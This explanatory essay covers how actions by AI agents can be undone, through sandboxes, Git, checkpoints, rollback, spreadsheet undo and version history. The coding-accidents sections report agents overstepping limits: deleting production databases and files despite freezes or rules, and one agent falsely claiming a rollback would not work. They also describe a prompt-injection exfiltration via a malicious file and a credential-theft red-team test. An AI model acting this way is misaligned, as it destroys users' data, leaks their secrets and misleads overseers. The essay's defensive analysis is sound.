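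The difficulty is in measuring the deviation. An obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but then breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead used relative reachability, which takes every possible state and averages how much harder it has become to reach:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

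R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

In one of the small simulated worlds used to test these measures, the agent had to move a box out of its way, and the shortest path pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay for good. Agents with the simple measure took that path, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer one that left the box where they could still move it.

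The choice of baseline mattered just as much. In another world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. This resembles the file recovery that erased a second writer's paragraph.

Using what would have happened if the agent had done nothing as the baseline prevented this but caused another problem. When the task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, some agents took it off, collected the reward and then put it back to break, as it would have done without them. The best baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With that baseline, relative reachability avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour.

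The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is practical only in such small worlds. An operator can still apply its reasoning by asking which options an action removes, and for whom, as well as whether the old state can be restored.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) offers an easier way to estimate whether a change can be undone. A neural network is given two moments from an agent's past in random order and learns to predict which came first. If it is very confident, the change from one to the other is probably irreversible. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the method by comparing a falling glass with a rubber ball. Recordings of a glass falling from a table and breaking always show the whole glass before the broken one, but when a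 ball falls and bounces back, either position can come first.

Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that this score is at least half the true probability of return under the agent's current policy. If the score is 0.05, the agent has at most a 10% chance of returning. But the score can also be low because the agent habitually does things in one order, even when it could reverse them. The researchers therefore assumed that the agent's behaviour varies enough to show what can be undone.

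They used the estimates either to reduce the reward for irreversible actions or to block those actions. They tested blocking on a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An agent that chose its moves at random, with the less reversible ones blocked, kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent had to cross a field without spoiling the grass. With blocking, it learned the task more slowly but never stepped on the grass during training. In both tests, the network had first learned from recordings of an agent moving at random, so the mistakes it learned from had already been made.

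An agent with the penalty solved virtually all of 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck in a corner. By Ferret's estimate, only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible, but about half the levels require at least one. Banning irreversible actions would therefore have made about half the levels impossible. A ban works when the task never requires such an action. It would suit balancing a pole but not running a shop, where the agent has to make sales.

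Later researchers built on this method. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that uses a reversibility estimate to decide when to ask a human for help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a fixed distance ahead and using one threshold everywhere, and adds an explicit rollback step.

### What language-model agents took from this

Some work on language-model agents keeps the veto but replaces the learned estimates with written rules. Waghmare and Sufi name reset policies and relative reachability as forerunners of their work, but their program looks up a reversibility class that someone declared in advance. This makes sense for agents with access to live systems, because they shouldn't have to make a payment to find out that it can't be reversed.

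*POLAR* also uses handwritten rules. Before an agent changes anything, the system looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo the change and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. A step that only compensates for the change, rather than reversing it, scores lower, depending on what is lost. The weakest step determines the overall score, and the system refuses the agent's call if that score is below 0.80.

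In simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, the veto raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on the retail tasks. The score measures completed tasks but not prevented harm, so it can't show whether the lower scores were justified. Some retail tasks may require an action that nobody can fully reverse, just as a Sokoban level with a target against a wall requires a push that can't be undone.

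To make better use of undo, Yu, Yao and colleagues restored the environment to an earlier checkpoint but let the agent keep what it had learned from the failed attempt (*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, 2026). This should lower p in the formula on the next try. But the agent should keep only what is still true after the rollback. If it emptied a drawer, for example, the rollback refills the drawer, so a note that the drawer is empty would be false.

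Yu and colleagues' system also decides when to go back and how far. Going back too early cuts off an attempt that might have worked, while waiting too long lets later decisions build on the error. The system aims for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so the agent loses as little good work as possible. On three benchmarks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. It works only in environments that the system can restore.

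### When it pays to wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land when nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. If better information will arrive later, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

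A shop can face the same choice. Suppose its agent can order a batch of stock that the supplier won't take back. Having the stock this week is worth €20. From next week on, the batch will make €100 if demand is strong (a 60% chance) and lose €100 if demand is weak. Next week's sales figures will show whether demand is strong or weak.

- Order now: €20 + 0.6 × €100 − 0.4 × €100 = €40
- Wait, but ignore the new figures and order anyway: 0.6 × €100 − 0.4 × €100 = €20
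- Wait, and order only if demand is strong: 0.6 × €100 = €60

An agent that ignores the coming information will order now, because €40 is more than €20, while one that takes it into account will wait. The quasi-option value is the €40 difference between the last two lines.

Acting at once can still be right. If having the stock this week were worth more than €40 instead of €20, the agent would be right to order immediately. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility always rules out acting at once. Irreversibility counts against an action, and the agent's operator has to weigh it against the benefits.

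The argument also assumes that the information will arrive without the action. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is enough oil. The case for some action is stronger when acting is the only way to get the information. How much action is justified depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

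Fisher and Hanemann thought that, for environmental decisions, people could more often get the information in another way, such as through research. An agent can likewise find out whether a supplier accepts returns by reading the terms, and whether a script works by running it on a test copy. But it may be able to learn what customers will pay only by offering a real price. In that case, it can change the price of one product instead of the whole range, which limits L and still provides some information.

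Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* weighs the sunk (unrecoverable) costs of a regulation against the "sunk benefits" of preventing irreparable damage. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, on the law of environmental risk, recommends paying for the option to prevent an irreversible harm later, but warns that every choice may cause some harm of this kind.

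In the stock example, suppose the supplier has a probability s of selling out before next week. Waiting is then worth (1 − s) × €60, which is less than €40 if s is above one in three. Waiting also has a downside for an agent that finds a stolen password in use and could lock the account. If the agent waits an hour for approval, the owner can still decide to leave the account open, but the thief has another hour to copy customer records.

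## Code: what sandboxes and version control undo, and what they do not

Trial and error is easier in code than in most other work because programmers mostly change files, which computers can copy exactly. Suppose the developer of an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that applies a discount twice at the checkout. The agent works on a separate branch, runs its commands in a sandbox, tests several fixes, keeps one and discards the rest. As long as the agent changes only copies, the developer can undo almost any mistake it makes. But a coding agent often also has access to originals, such as the shop's live database.

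### Working on a branch

The agent first creates a branch, a line of work separate from the main version of the code. In Git, each commit records the project's files at one moment and points to the commit before it. The agent's commits don't change the main version until someone merges the branch into it. If the agent breaks the discount calculation, the developer can go back to an earlier commit or delete the branch.

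Git can restore only what someone has committed. If the agent overwrites an hour of uncommitted edits, Git has no copy of them. Most projects also tell Git to ignore certain files, such as installed packages and files with passwords. The database that the code uses is usually outside Git too. If the agent blames a bug on an old table of discount codes and deletes the table, reverting its commit restores the code that reads the table but not the discount codes themselves.

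Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project folder, so one command can delete both the files and their history. Developers usually have a second copy on a hosting service such as GitHub, but it includes only the commits that someone has pushed (uploaded) there.

### Running in a sandbox

To test its fixes, the agent has to run commands, and a command can change far more than the project. Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic added in October 2025, limits access to files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why neither limit is enough without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the developer's login keys to a stranger. An agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and give itself network access. The limits also apply to any program the agent's commands start.

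Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the company's post, reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in internal use. The agent can do most of its work within the sandbox's limits without asking. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see 8, and might read them more carefully. The figure doesn't measure accidents, so it doesn't show that anyone's files became safer. Anthropic's staff may also use the tool differently from its customers.

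Data can leave even a sandbox that works as designed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Cowork may contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to run. Outsiders found that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own token.

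Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything the agent can do there. A developer who approves a code-hosting site so that the agent can download packages may therefore also let it upload the shop's code. Restoring the files afterwards would not undo the leak.

A sandbox also has to start quickly, since an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a Linux sandbox that starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for Docker, a common tool for isolating programs. Their sandbox needs no administrator rights and can hold back a command's changes to files so the developer can review them before applying or discarding them.

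### Trying several fixes at once

The agent has three possible fixes for the discount bug. It could try them one after another, but it would have to clean up after each failure. It could also copy the whole project three times, which takes time and disk space.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, use copy-on-write storage instead. All the attempts share the original files at first. When an attempt first changes a file, the system gives it a private copy. When an attempt deletes a file, the system only adds a marker that hides the original from that attempt. Each attempt therefore seems to have the whole project to itself, while the disk stores only the differences.

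While the attempts run, nobody can change the original, so there is nothing to reconcile later. The first attempt to succeed applies all its changes to the original in one step, and the system invalidates the others. An attempt can split into more attempts, which commit their changes to the attempt they came from. Discarding a failed attempt takes almost no effort, because the original never changed.

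In preliminary tests, creating a branch took less than 0.35 ms regardless of the project's size, and committing a small change took less than 1 ms. Unlike Claude Code's checkpoints, the system captures every change to the project's files, including those from installing packages, because it works at the level of the file system. Wang and Zheng also propose an addition to Linux that would reliably stop every program an attempt had started, but only the file system exists as working software.

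The first attempt to succeed isn't necessarily the best. A fix that removes discounts altogether might pass a test that checks only whether the discount applies twice. The system's software library can also run all the attempts and keep the highest-scoring one, but that works only as well as the scoring. Discarding a bad attempt takes almost no effort with forking, but forking doesn't help anyone notice that the attempt they kept is wrong.

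### Restoring files and running programs together

Some of the agent's work exists only in memory. For example, it may have started a test version of the shop and filled a basket with discounted products. If the developer restores only the files, the running program still relies on contents that are no longer on the disk. Restoring only the program's memory can also cause a mismatch, because the files may have changed in the meantime.

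In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) save and restore files and running programs together. They found that an agent's step changed on average only about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files, so their system saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and adds an empty one on top. To go back, it switches to an earlier set of layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy from which it can quickly start a new one.

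Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with other methods. The figures for Git and Docker are typical ranges, while the other three come from measurements on coding tasks. CubeSandbox and E2B run the agent in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer.

| Method | Restores running programs | Time to save | Time to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (an extra working folder) | No | 100–1,000 ms | 100–1,000 ms |
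| Docker, saving and restarting | No | 50–10,000 ms | 1,000–10,000 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Yes | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the language model's next response, so saving doesn't delay the agent. When an agent explored many possible fixes and often returned to earlier checkpoints, the other systems spent 39–51% of the total time on saving and restoring, compared with 1–2% for DeltaBox. Speed also matters for safety, because if a checkpoint takes a second, a developer may save one only before steps that look risky, and the harmful step may be one that looked routine.

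DeltaBox requires changing the kernel, the core of the operating system, which many companies don't allow on shared computers. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that needs no kernel change. It runs without administrator rights on Linux, macOS and Windows, and it can duplicate a running sandbox, including its programs, memory, files and internal network.

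With one chip-design program, duplicating a session took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5, and sessions running side by side used 31–72% less memory. With another, whole jobs ran about twice as fast on small designs and at least eight times as fast on larger ones. Chip-design programs can keep hundreds of gigabytes in memory, so the gain would probably be much smaller for an agent fixing a web shop.

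### Deciding when to go back

A checkpoint is useful only if a person or a rule triggers a return to it. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, automates this step by treating each command like a database transaction. The prototype runs read-only commands immediately and blocks those on a list of destructive commands. Before any other command, it copies the project. It restores the copy if the command returns an error code and deletes the copy if the command returns a success code.

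The prototype handled all 80 test commands correctly. It blocked the 20 destructive ones and rolled back the 20 that failed. But a command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, because an error code shows only whether the command ran. Unless that command was on its list of blocked commands, the prototype would then discard the checkpoint, which holds the only copy of the folder. It is safer to keep the checkpoint at least until the tests have run, and longer if storage allows.

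Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, which seems to be a miscalculation. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds with the prototype and 4.69 without it, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra time went into copying a 250-megabyte project folder, and copy-on-write storage would avoid most of that.

### External effects and repeated payments

All these systems restore only what is inside the sandbox. If the agent tests its discount fix by emailing a voucher to a real customer, going back to a checkpoint removes the agent's record of the email, but the customer still has the voucher. Yan makes the same point about web requests and suggests that a future version should compensate for external effects, for example by sending a command to shut down a cloud server the agent had rented.

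A rollback can even repeat an external effect. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes a payment and then crashes. The software around it restores the last checkpoint, from before the payment. The agent now has no record of paying, so it pays again.

Payment services normally prevent duplicate charges with reference numbers. If a program can't tell whether a payment went through, it sends the same request with the same number, and the service ignores the duplicate. This works because an ordinary program repeats its request exactly. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may give it a new number, so the service treats it as a new payment.

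Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and one language model. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs in which they restored a checkpoint, and in none of the 10 runs without one. They also looked at 12 agent frameworks, the software developers use to build and run agents, and for each one found user reports of related problems, such as duplicate emails and repeated charges.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore permissions it has already used. If a manager approves one deletion and someone then restores the agent to the moment before it used that approval, the agent has the approval again. In the tests, a service that didn't track used approvals accepted it a second time in both attempts, while a service that tracked them rejected it.

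Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that a rollback doesn't erase. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new action with the log. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, the system would return the earlier result without paying again. If the agent tried to pay a different recipient, the system would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new line of work. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built this, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since tested five frameworks against a formal definition of correct resumption and provides a fix for the component that saves checkpoints.

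An operator can also prevent many duplicate payments more simply, by having ordinary software derive the reference number from the invoice, so that a restored agent that tries to pay the same invoice would send the same number. The agent should also keep a list of its external actions when the rest of its state is restored. Yu and colleagues let an agent remember what it learned from a failed attempt, and the same notes should include what it has already paid.

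### Four accidents and what was missing

The conditions for exact restoration are a full record, the authority to write it back and no outsider involved. Four accidents with coding agents show how these conditions can fail. The accidents are known because someone publicised them, so they can't show how often such accidents happen. News reports about them also contain errors. For example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic.

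In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly said that a rollback would not work. The record of the database still existed, and the agent's statement was the obstacle to restoring it. The freeze did not protect the database because the agent still had the access it needed to delete it. Operators should test whether a restore works before anything goes wrong, rather than rely on the agent's opinion.

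In April 2026, PocketOS founder Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer) wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single call deleted the company's production database and all volume-level backups. The volume is the virtual disk that held the data. The deletion took nine seconds.

Mallett quotes Crane as saying that the last three months of reservations were gone, which suggests that PocketOS still had an older copy. A newer record existed, but only Railway could restore it. The condition about outsiders was not met either, because car-rental businesses had to work without their bookings during the outage. The agent had reportedly also ignored a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission, but nothing enforced that rule, as with the freeze at Replit.

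In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal website's live database to repair the database's structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent used the database tool Prisma to run a command that compares two versions of a structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database to work in, but the agent gave it the address of the live one, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

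In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), writing for the company that makes Prisma, explains that the tool emptied the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The manual warned users not to enter the live database's address as the shadow database. The command was destructive only because it was given that address. A rule based on the command's name would probably have let it through, since nobody would expect a comparison to delete anything.

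Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, lists what the site lost, including its user accounts, its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated description, so two of them, for blog posts and access keys, were missing. The developer's backups covered only part of the data. Other material came from copies elsewhere, and the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. Most of the content came back, but because the record was incomplete, the recovery was partly restoration and partly compensation.

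In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, then fix and test the copies without touching the originals. Working on copies is the right way to let an agent explore, and the first ten of eleven tasks went well, but 48,000 files were then deleted by accident. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the accident for the technology site TechRadar, and *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on that report, gives the details.

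The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, it followed the pointers and deleted the files there. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the clean-up script itself. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to go and 48,218 were working files. It deleted more than 450 working files a second, so the developer had little chance to interrupt it.

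The deletion also damaged the Git repository, which the same script could reach. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents and the history needed to restore them were gone. The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online, and the reports don't cover whether the developer recovered the files from elsewhere.

The separation between copy and original existed only in the agent's instructions and the folder names. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the test copy could have prevented the deletion, but only if it checked where each pointer led. Anthropic warns developers of such systems that a pointer inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. A preview of file changes, like the one in Sandlock, would also have shown tens of thousands of unexpected deletions. But the accident happened on Windows, while Sandlock runs only on Linux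 and Anthropic describes its own sandbox as using features of macOS and Linux.

Cleaning up is risky because it means deleting things. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar case, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. An operator who lets an agent undo its own mistakes should treat each undo as a new action with its own class.

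In both the July and September accidents, the agent told the developer about its mistake soon after making it. This helped little because the developers lacked a complete and separate record.

### Keeping credentials, backups and publication out of reach

An agent's work on code can be undone only while the agent has no access to credentials for live systems, backups, or a way to publish. A sandbox can enforce this, but only if the operator keeps these things out of it.

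**Credentials.** When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the developer's Git credentials stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends its changes to a separate program, which checks them, adds the credentials and forwards the changes to GitHub. The program accepts changes only to the branch set for that session. The agent can submit its discount fix, but it can't overwrite the main version or use the credentials for anything else.

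An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why credentials shouldn't be where an agent can read them. A researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like a routine task but included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was no obvious sign of an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

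Better tools can remove some of the danger. Madden argues that accidents like the one in July are failures of tools more than of agents, and that warnings don't help much. When a warning stops a command that runs unattended, the error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to complete the command will use it. The new version of Prisma has no command for emptying a database, doesn't need a shadow database, and won't apply a change to a database that isn't in the expected state.

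Madden is promoting a product, but the argument fits the July accident well because that mistake would no longer be possible. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma therefore announced a service that would make changes on the agent's behalf, so the agent would never hold the password. The service could first try the changes on a copy of the database, then take a backup immediately before the real change.

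A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. PocketOS had backups, but one call deleted them along with the database. Madden mentions another accident in which an agent deleted a cloud database and its snapshots. Keeping backups in a separate account, under a password that isn't on the developer's machine, would prevent this. For code, regularly pushing commits to a hosting service that doesn't let the agent delete or rewrite them helps. Cowork lets users share a folder in a mode that allows the agent to read and write files but not delete them. The agent could still overwrite a file with nonsense, so this mode can't replace a backup.

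While the discount fix is on the agent's branch, nobody outside the project depends on it. Once the shop runs the new code, customers place orders with whatever discount it calculates, and reverting the commit corrects only later orders. Reverting also doesn't remove copies of published code that other people downloaded before anyone noticed a mistake. If the code contained a password, the only remedy is to change the password. The agent can safely prepare a release, but merging it and putting it online should require a permission the agent doesn't have.

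These limits also make an agent less useful, and companies don't always accept them. An agent that runs in a temporary sandbox without access to the user's files can do little damage, but it also can't do much of a developer's work. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. A company that makes the same choice can no longer count on the sandbox to limit the damage, so it needs a recovery window for every live system the agent can change, like the 48 hours Railway now applies to all deletions.

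## Spreadsheets: what undo and version history recover

Suppose the shop owner keeps costs, margins and selling prices in an Excel workbook and asks an agent to enter a supplier's new costs while a colleague updates the stock sheet in the same file. If the agent makes a mistake, the owner has up to four ways to recover. The table describes them for a file in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's cloud storage.

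| Way back | What it restores | How long it lasts | Does the colleague's work survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo list | The latest actions, newest first | 100 actions by default, while the workbook stays open | Normally yes |
| Version history | The whole file | 500 versions by default | Only if someone copies the old cells across by hand |
| Log of changed cells | Nothing by itself, but it shows old values that someone can re-enter | Up to 365 days | Yes |
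| Copy made beforehand | Nothing needs restoring, because the original never changed | As long as someone keeps it | Yes, but someone has to transfer the agent's changes |

### What the undo list misses

Users can undo changes even after saving the workbook, according to Microsoft's *Undo, redo, or repeat an action*. But running a macro, a small program stored in the workbook, clears the list of changes that can be undone.

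Excel users have been able to undo edits by agents that run as third-party add-ins, such as Claude for Excel, only since September 2025 (Wu, 2025, *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins*). Before then, an edit by such an add-in erased the user's whole undo list. By default, each batch of changes that an add-in sends to Excel now counts as one undo step. Developers can combine batches into one step, but only within a 120-second limit. An agent that works for half an hour may therefore leave more than 100 steps, in which case the oldest drop off the list.

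Excel also can't undo some add-in commands, and after any of them, the user can't undo anything that came before it. Microsoft's table of these commands includes deleting or copying a sheet, changing its protection, and refreshing data connections or linked workbooks. In Excel for Windows and Mac, renaming, moving or hiding a sheet has the same effect. If the agent enters 300 new costs and then renames the sheet "Costs 2027", the owner can no longer undo the 300 entries.

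Excel's undo command doesn't reverse edits by Office Scripts, another way to automate the program, so the user has to restore an earlier version, as Microsoft's *Undo the changes made by Office Scripts* explains. A coding agent that edits the saved file with a Python program leaves nothing in Excel's undo list either. The owner should find out how an agent edits the workbook before relying on undo.

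Each user has a separate undo list, so undoing the agent's edits should not affect the colleague's stock figures. But a user on Microsoft's support forum reported a test in which one person's undo deleted another's entry (Anonymous, 2022, *Excel workbook open by multiple users has random undo behaviour*), though the person who replied could not reproduce the problem. The owner's edits are less safe because they share a list with the agent's, and undo first removes anything the owner has typed since the agent finished.

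### Earlier versions, the change log and copies

Microsoft's *Restore a previous version of an Excel file* warns that restoring an earlier version replaces the current file and erases any later updates. If an agent enters wrong costs at 10:00 and the owner restores the 9:55 version at 16:00, the owner also erases six hours of a colleague's stock figures. The owner can avoid this by opening the old version and copying only the cost column into the current one.

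New document libraries and OneDrive accounts keep up to 500 versions of each file by default, with no expiry date (Microsoft's *Set default organization version limits for new document libraries and OneDrive accounts*). A workbook that gains ten versions a day reaches that limit in 50 days. Administrators can set lower limits or an expiry date. When the system deletes versions that exceed these limits, they bypass the recycle bin, so nobody can recover them from there (Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive*).

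Microsoft recommends an automatic setting that deletes some older versions. It keeps all versions from the first 30 days, up to the limit of 500, then one per hour until day 60, one per day until day 180 and one per week after that. If the agent made a mistake at 15:00 and the owner discovers it three months later, the last good version is from the start of that day, so it lacks the morning's work.

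With Show Changes, Excel's log of changed cells, the owner can remove the agent's edits and keep everyone else's. The log lists who changed which cell and when, along with the previous value (Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*), so the owner can look up the old costs and type them back in. Users can also ask Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which changes it has made (Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*). The answer comes from the same log, so it has the same gaps.

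Some of those gaps affect agents in particular. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* warns that previous values may be missing if code or an add-in made the edit. The log may therefore show that Claude for Excel changed a cost but not what it was before. The log also omits changes to formatting, charts and PivotTables (summary tables), and it can be empty after someone saves a copy or edits the file in an old version of Excel. The owner then has to look for the old values in an earlier version of the file.

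Working on a copy avoids most of these problems. Anthropic advises users to start from a trusted copy before asking Claude for wide-ranging edits, and Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests turning autosave off to experiment. A copy resembles a branch in Git, but merging the results back into the original takes more work. While the agent fills in costs on the copy, the colleague keeps changing the original. If the owner then replaces the original with the copy, the colleague's changes disappear, so someone has to transfer the new costs into the original instead.

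### Safeguards in Copilot and Claude for Excel

According to Microsoft, Copilot in Excel edits the workbook directly in edit mode, plans before editing in plan mode, and leaves the workbook unchanged in chat mode. Users can watch the edits appear and stop them with a button. Once someone saves Copilot's changes, everyone with access to the file can see them, including colleagues who have it open. If the changes are wrong, Microsoft advises undoing them or going back to an earlier version.

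Claude for Excel relies more on checking with the user beforehand. It warns them before overwriting existing data and asks for confirmation before a risky operation. It also can't run macros.

An overwrite warning addresses a real weakness of agents. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) altered the environments of ordinary desktop tasks so that a convenient shortcut would do damage, such as overwriting something or editing too much, but every task could still be finished safely. The agent completed 17 of the 45 tasks unsafely. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, since these tasks were designed to elicit unsafe behavior.

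But the warning can't catch a wrong formula in an empty cell, because nothing is being overwritten. A plan may not reveal the error either. The plan "Apply the 30% margin to the new costs" is sound, even if the agent then writes a formula that refers to last year's costs. Microsoft advises against using Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, and Anthropic advises against using Claude for audit-critical calculations without verification. Both companies tell users to check the results, so catching these errors depends largely on how well people check spreadsheets.

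### How many errors people find

People who inspect spreadsheets find little more than half of the errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In most such experiments, researchers plant the errors, which might make them easier or harder to find than real ones. But inspectors found a similar share of naturally made errors, 54 of 97, in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). Two auditing programs found almost none.

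Programmers are no better at finding errors by reading code than people are at finding them in spreadsheets. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people working alone find 50–60% of planted spreadsheet errors and 40–60% of errors in software, while groups find 70–80% of the software errors. Code is safer to experiment with mainly because programmers also run tests. If an agent breaks the discount calculation in a shop's code, a test can fail within seconds. Most workbooks have nothing that would flag a broken margin formula, and the cell still shows a plausible price.

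These inspectors looked at every cell, which an owner skimming an agent's 300 changes probably won't do. In the earlier example, lowering the detection rate from 95% to 60% raises the average cost of a try from €2.60 to about €20. The inspectors were also looking for human errors, and agents may make different ones.

An error can go unnoticed long past the point when it was easy to reverse. The owner might discover the wrong margin only when the quarter's profit looks too low. By then the undo list is gone, the remaining versions may be far apart, and colleagues have built other sheets on the wrong prices. Restoring the old file would undo three months of their work, so the owner has to correct the formula and trace its effects by hand.

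The owner can add simple checks to the workbook. One cell could count the products priced below cost, and another could compare the total of the new costs with the supplier's total. These checks work best if the agent can't edit them and someone looks at them before closing the file.

### How often agents get workbooks wrong

Agents can build most of a workbook correctly and still leave errors in it. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 321 business tasks. In financial modelling, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got about 90% of the target cells right on average, but only 34% of its workbooks were entirely correct. The average modelling task had about 1,160 cells to change, so a 10% error rate would leave more than 100 cells wrong. One mistake early in a chain of formulas can cause many of these errors.

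Finding errors was harder than building workbooks. Asked to repair a faulty workbook without being told where the faults were, Claude Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in only 12% of cases. A second agent asked to check the first one's work is therefore likely to miss some errors, although the models tested date from early 2026 and newer ones are better.

Scores have risen on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which asks agents to build financial models that would take an expert at least five hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an early-2026 model, scored about 53%, while the leader in October, Claude Fable 5.1, scored about 77%. The scores include partial credit, so they don't mean that 77% of the workbooks were correct. When Fable built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numerical values. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if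 one of those cells contains a wrong number. A reviewer who clicks through the formulas one at a time could therefore approve a workbook with wrong results.

*MBABench* (2026), another test of financial tasks, found that the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT often typed in fixed values instead of formulas. The values were usually correct. But if the agent enters a selling price of €13 instead of a formula that adds 30% to the cost, the price stays at €13 when the cost rises. An owner who checks the cell before then will find nothing wrong.

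Changes to a sheet's structure also cause delayed errors. In *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) found evidence that such changes may be a common and serious risk, because formulas don't always adjust as users expect. For example, an agent might add a product below the last row of a list, outside the range the total covers.

Agents also misread workbooks that they don't change. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 70 requests from professionals, each about a complete workbook or data file. An answer passed only if it met every criterion. The best of 20 configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median was 19.3%. The professionals had chosen work that AI models had already failed at, so agents would probably do better on a typical request.

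In one failed attempt, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet, but another sheet showed that only one was cleared. In another task, a filter hid a row needed for the answer. The agent hasn't changed anything in cases like these, so the change log doesn't show the error, and there is no cell to restore if someone acts on the wrong answer.

### How a workbook reaches the outside world

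A workbook can affect other files, computers and people, and none of the four ways back reverses those effects.

Another workbook may have a live link that reads prices from the one the agent is editing. When the linked workbook refreshes, it picks up the agent's mistake, and restoring the edited workbook doesn't correct the linked one until it refreshes again. Having the agent work on a copy helps as long as the linked workbook still reads from the original, but the copy keeps its own connections to outside data.

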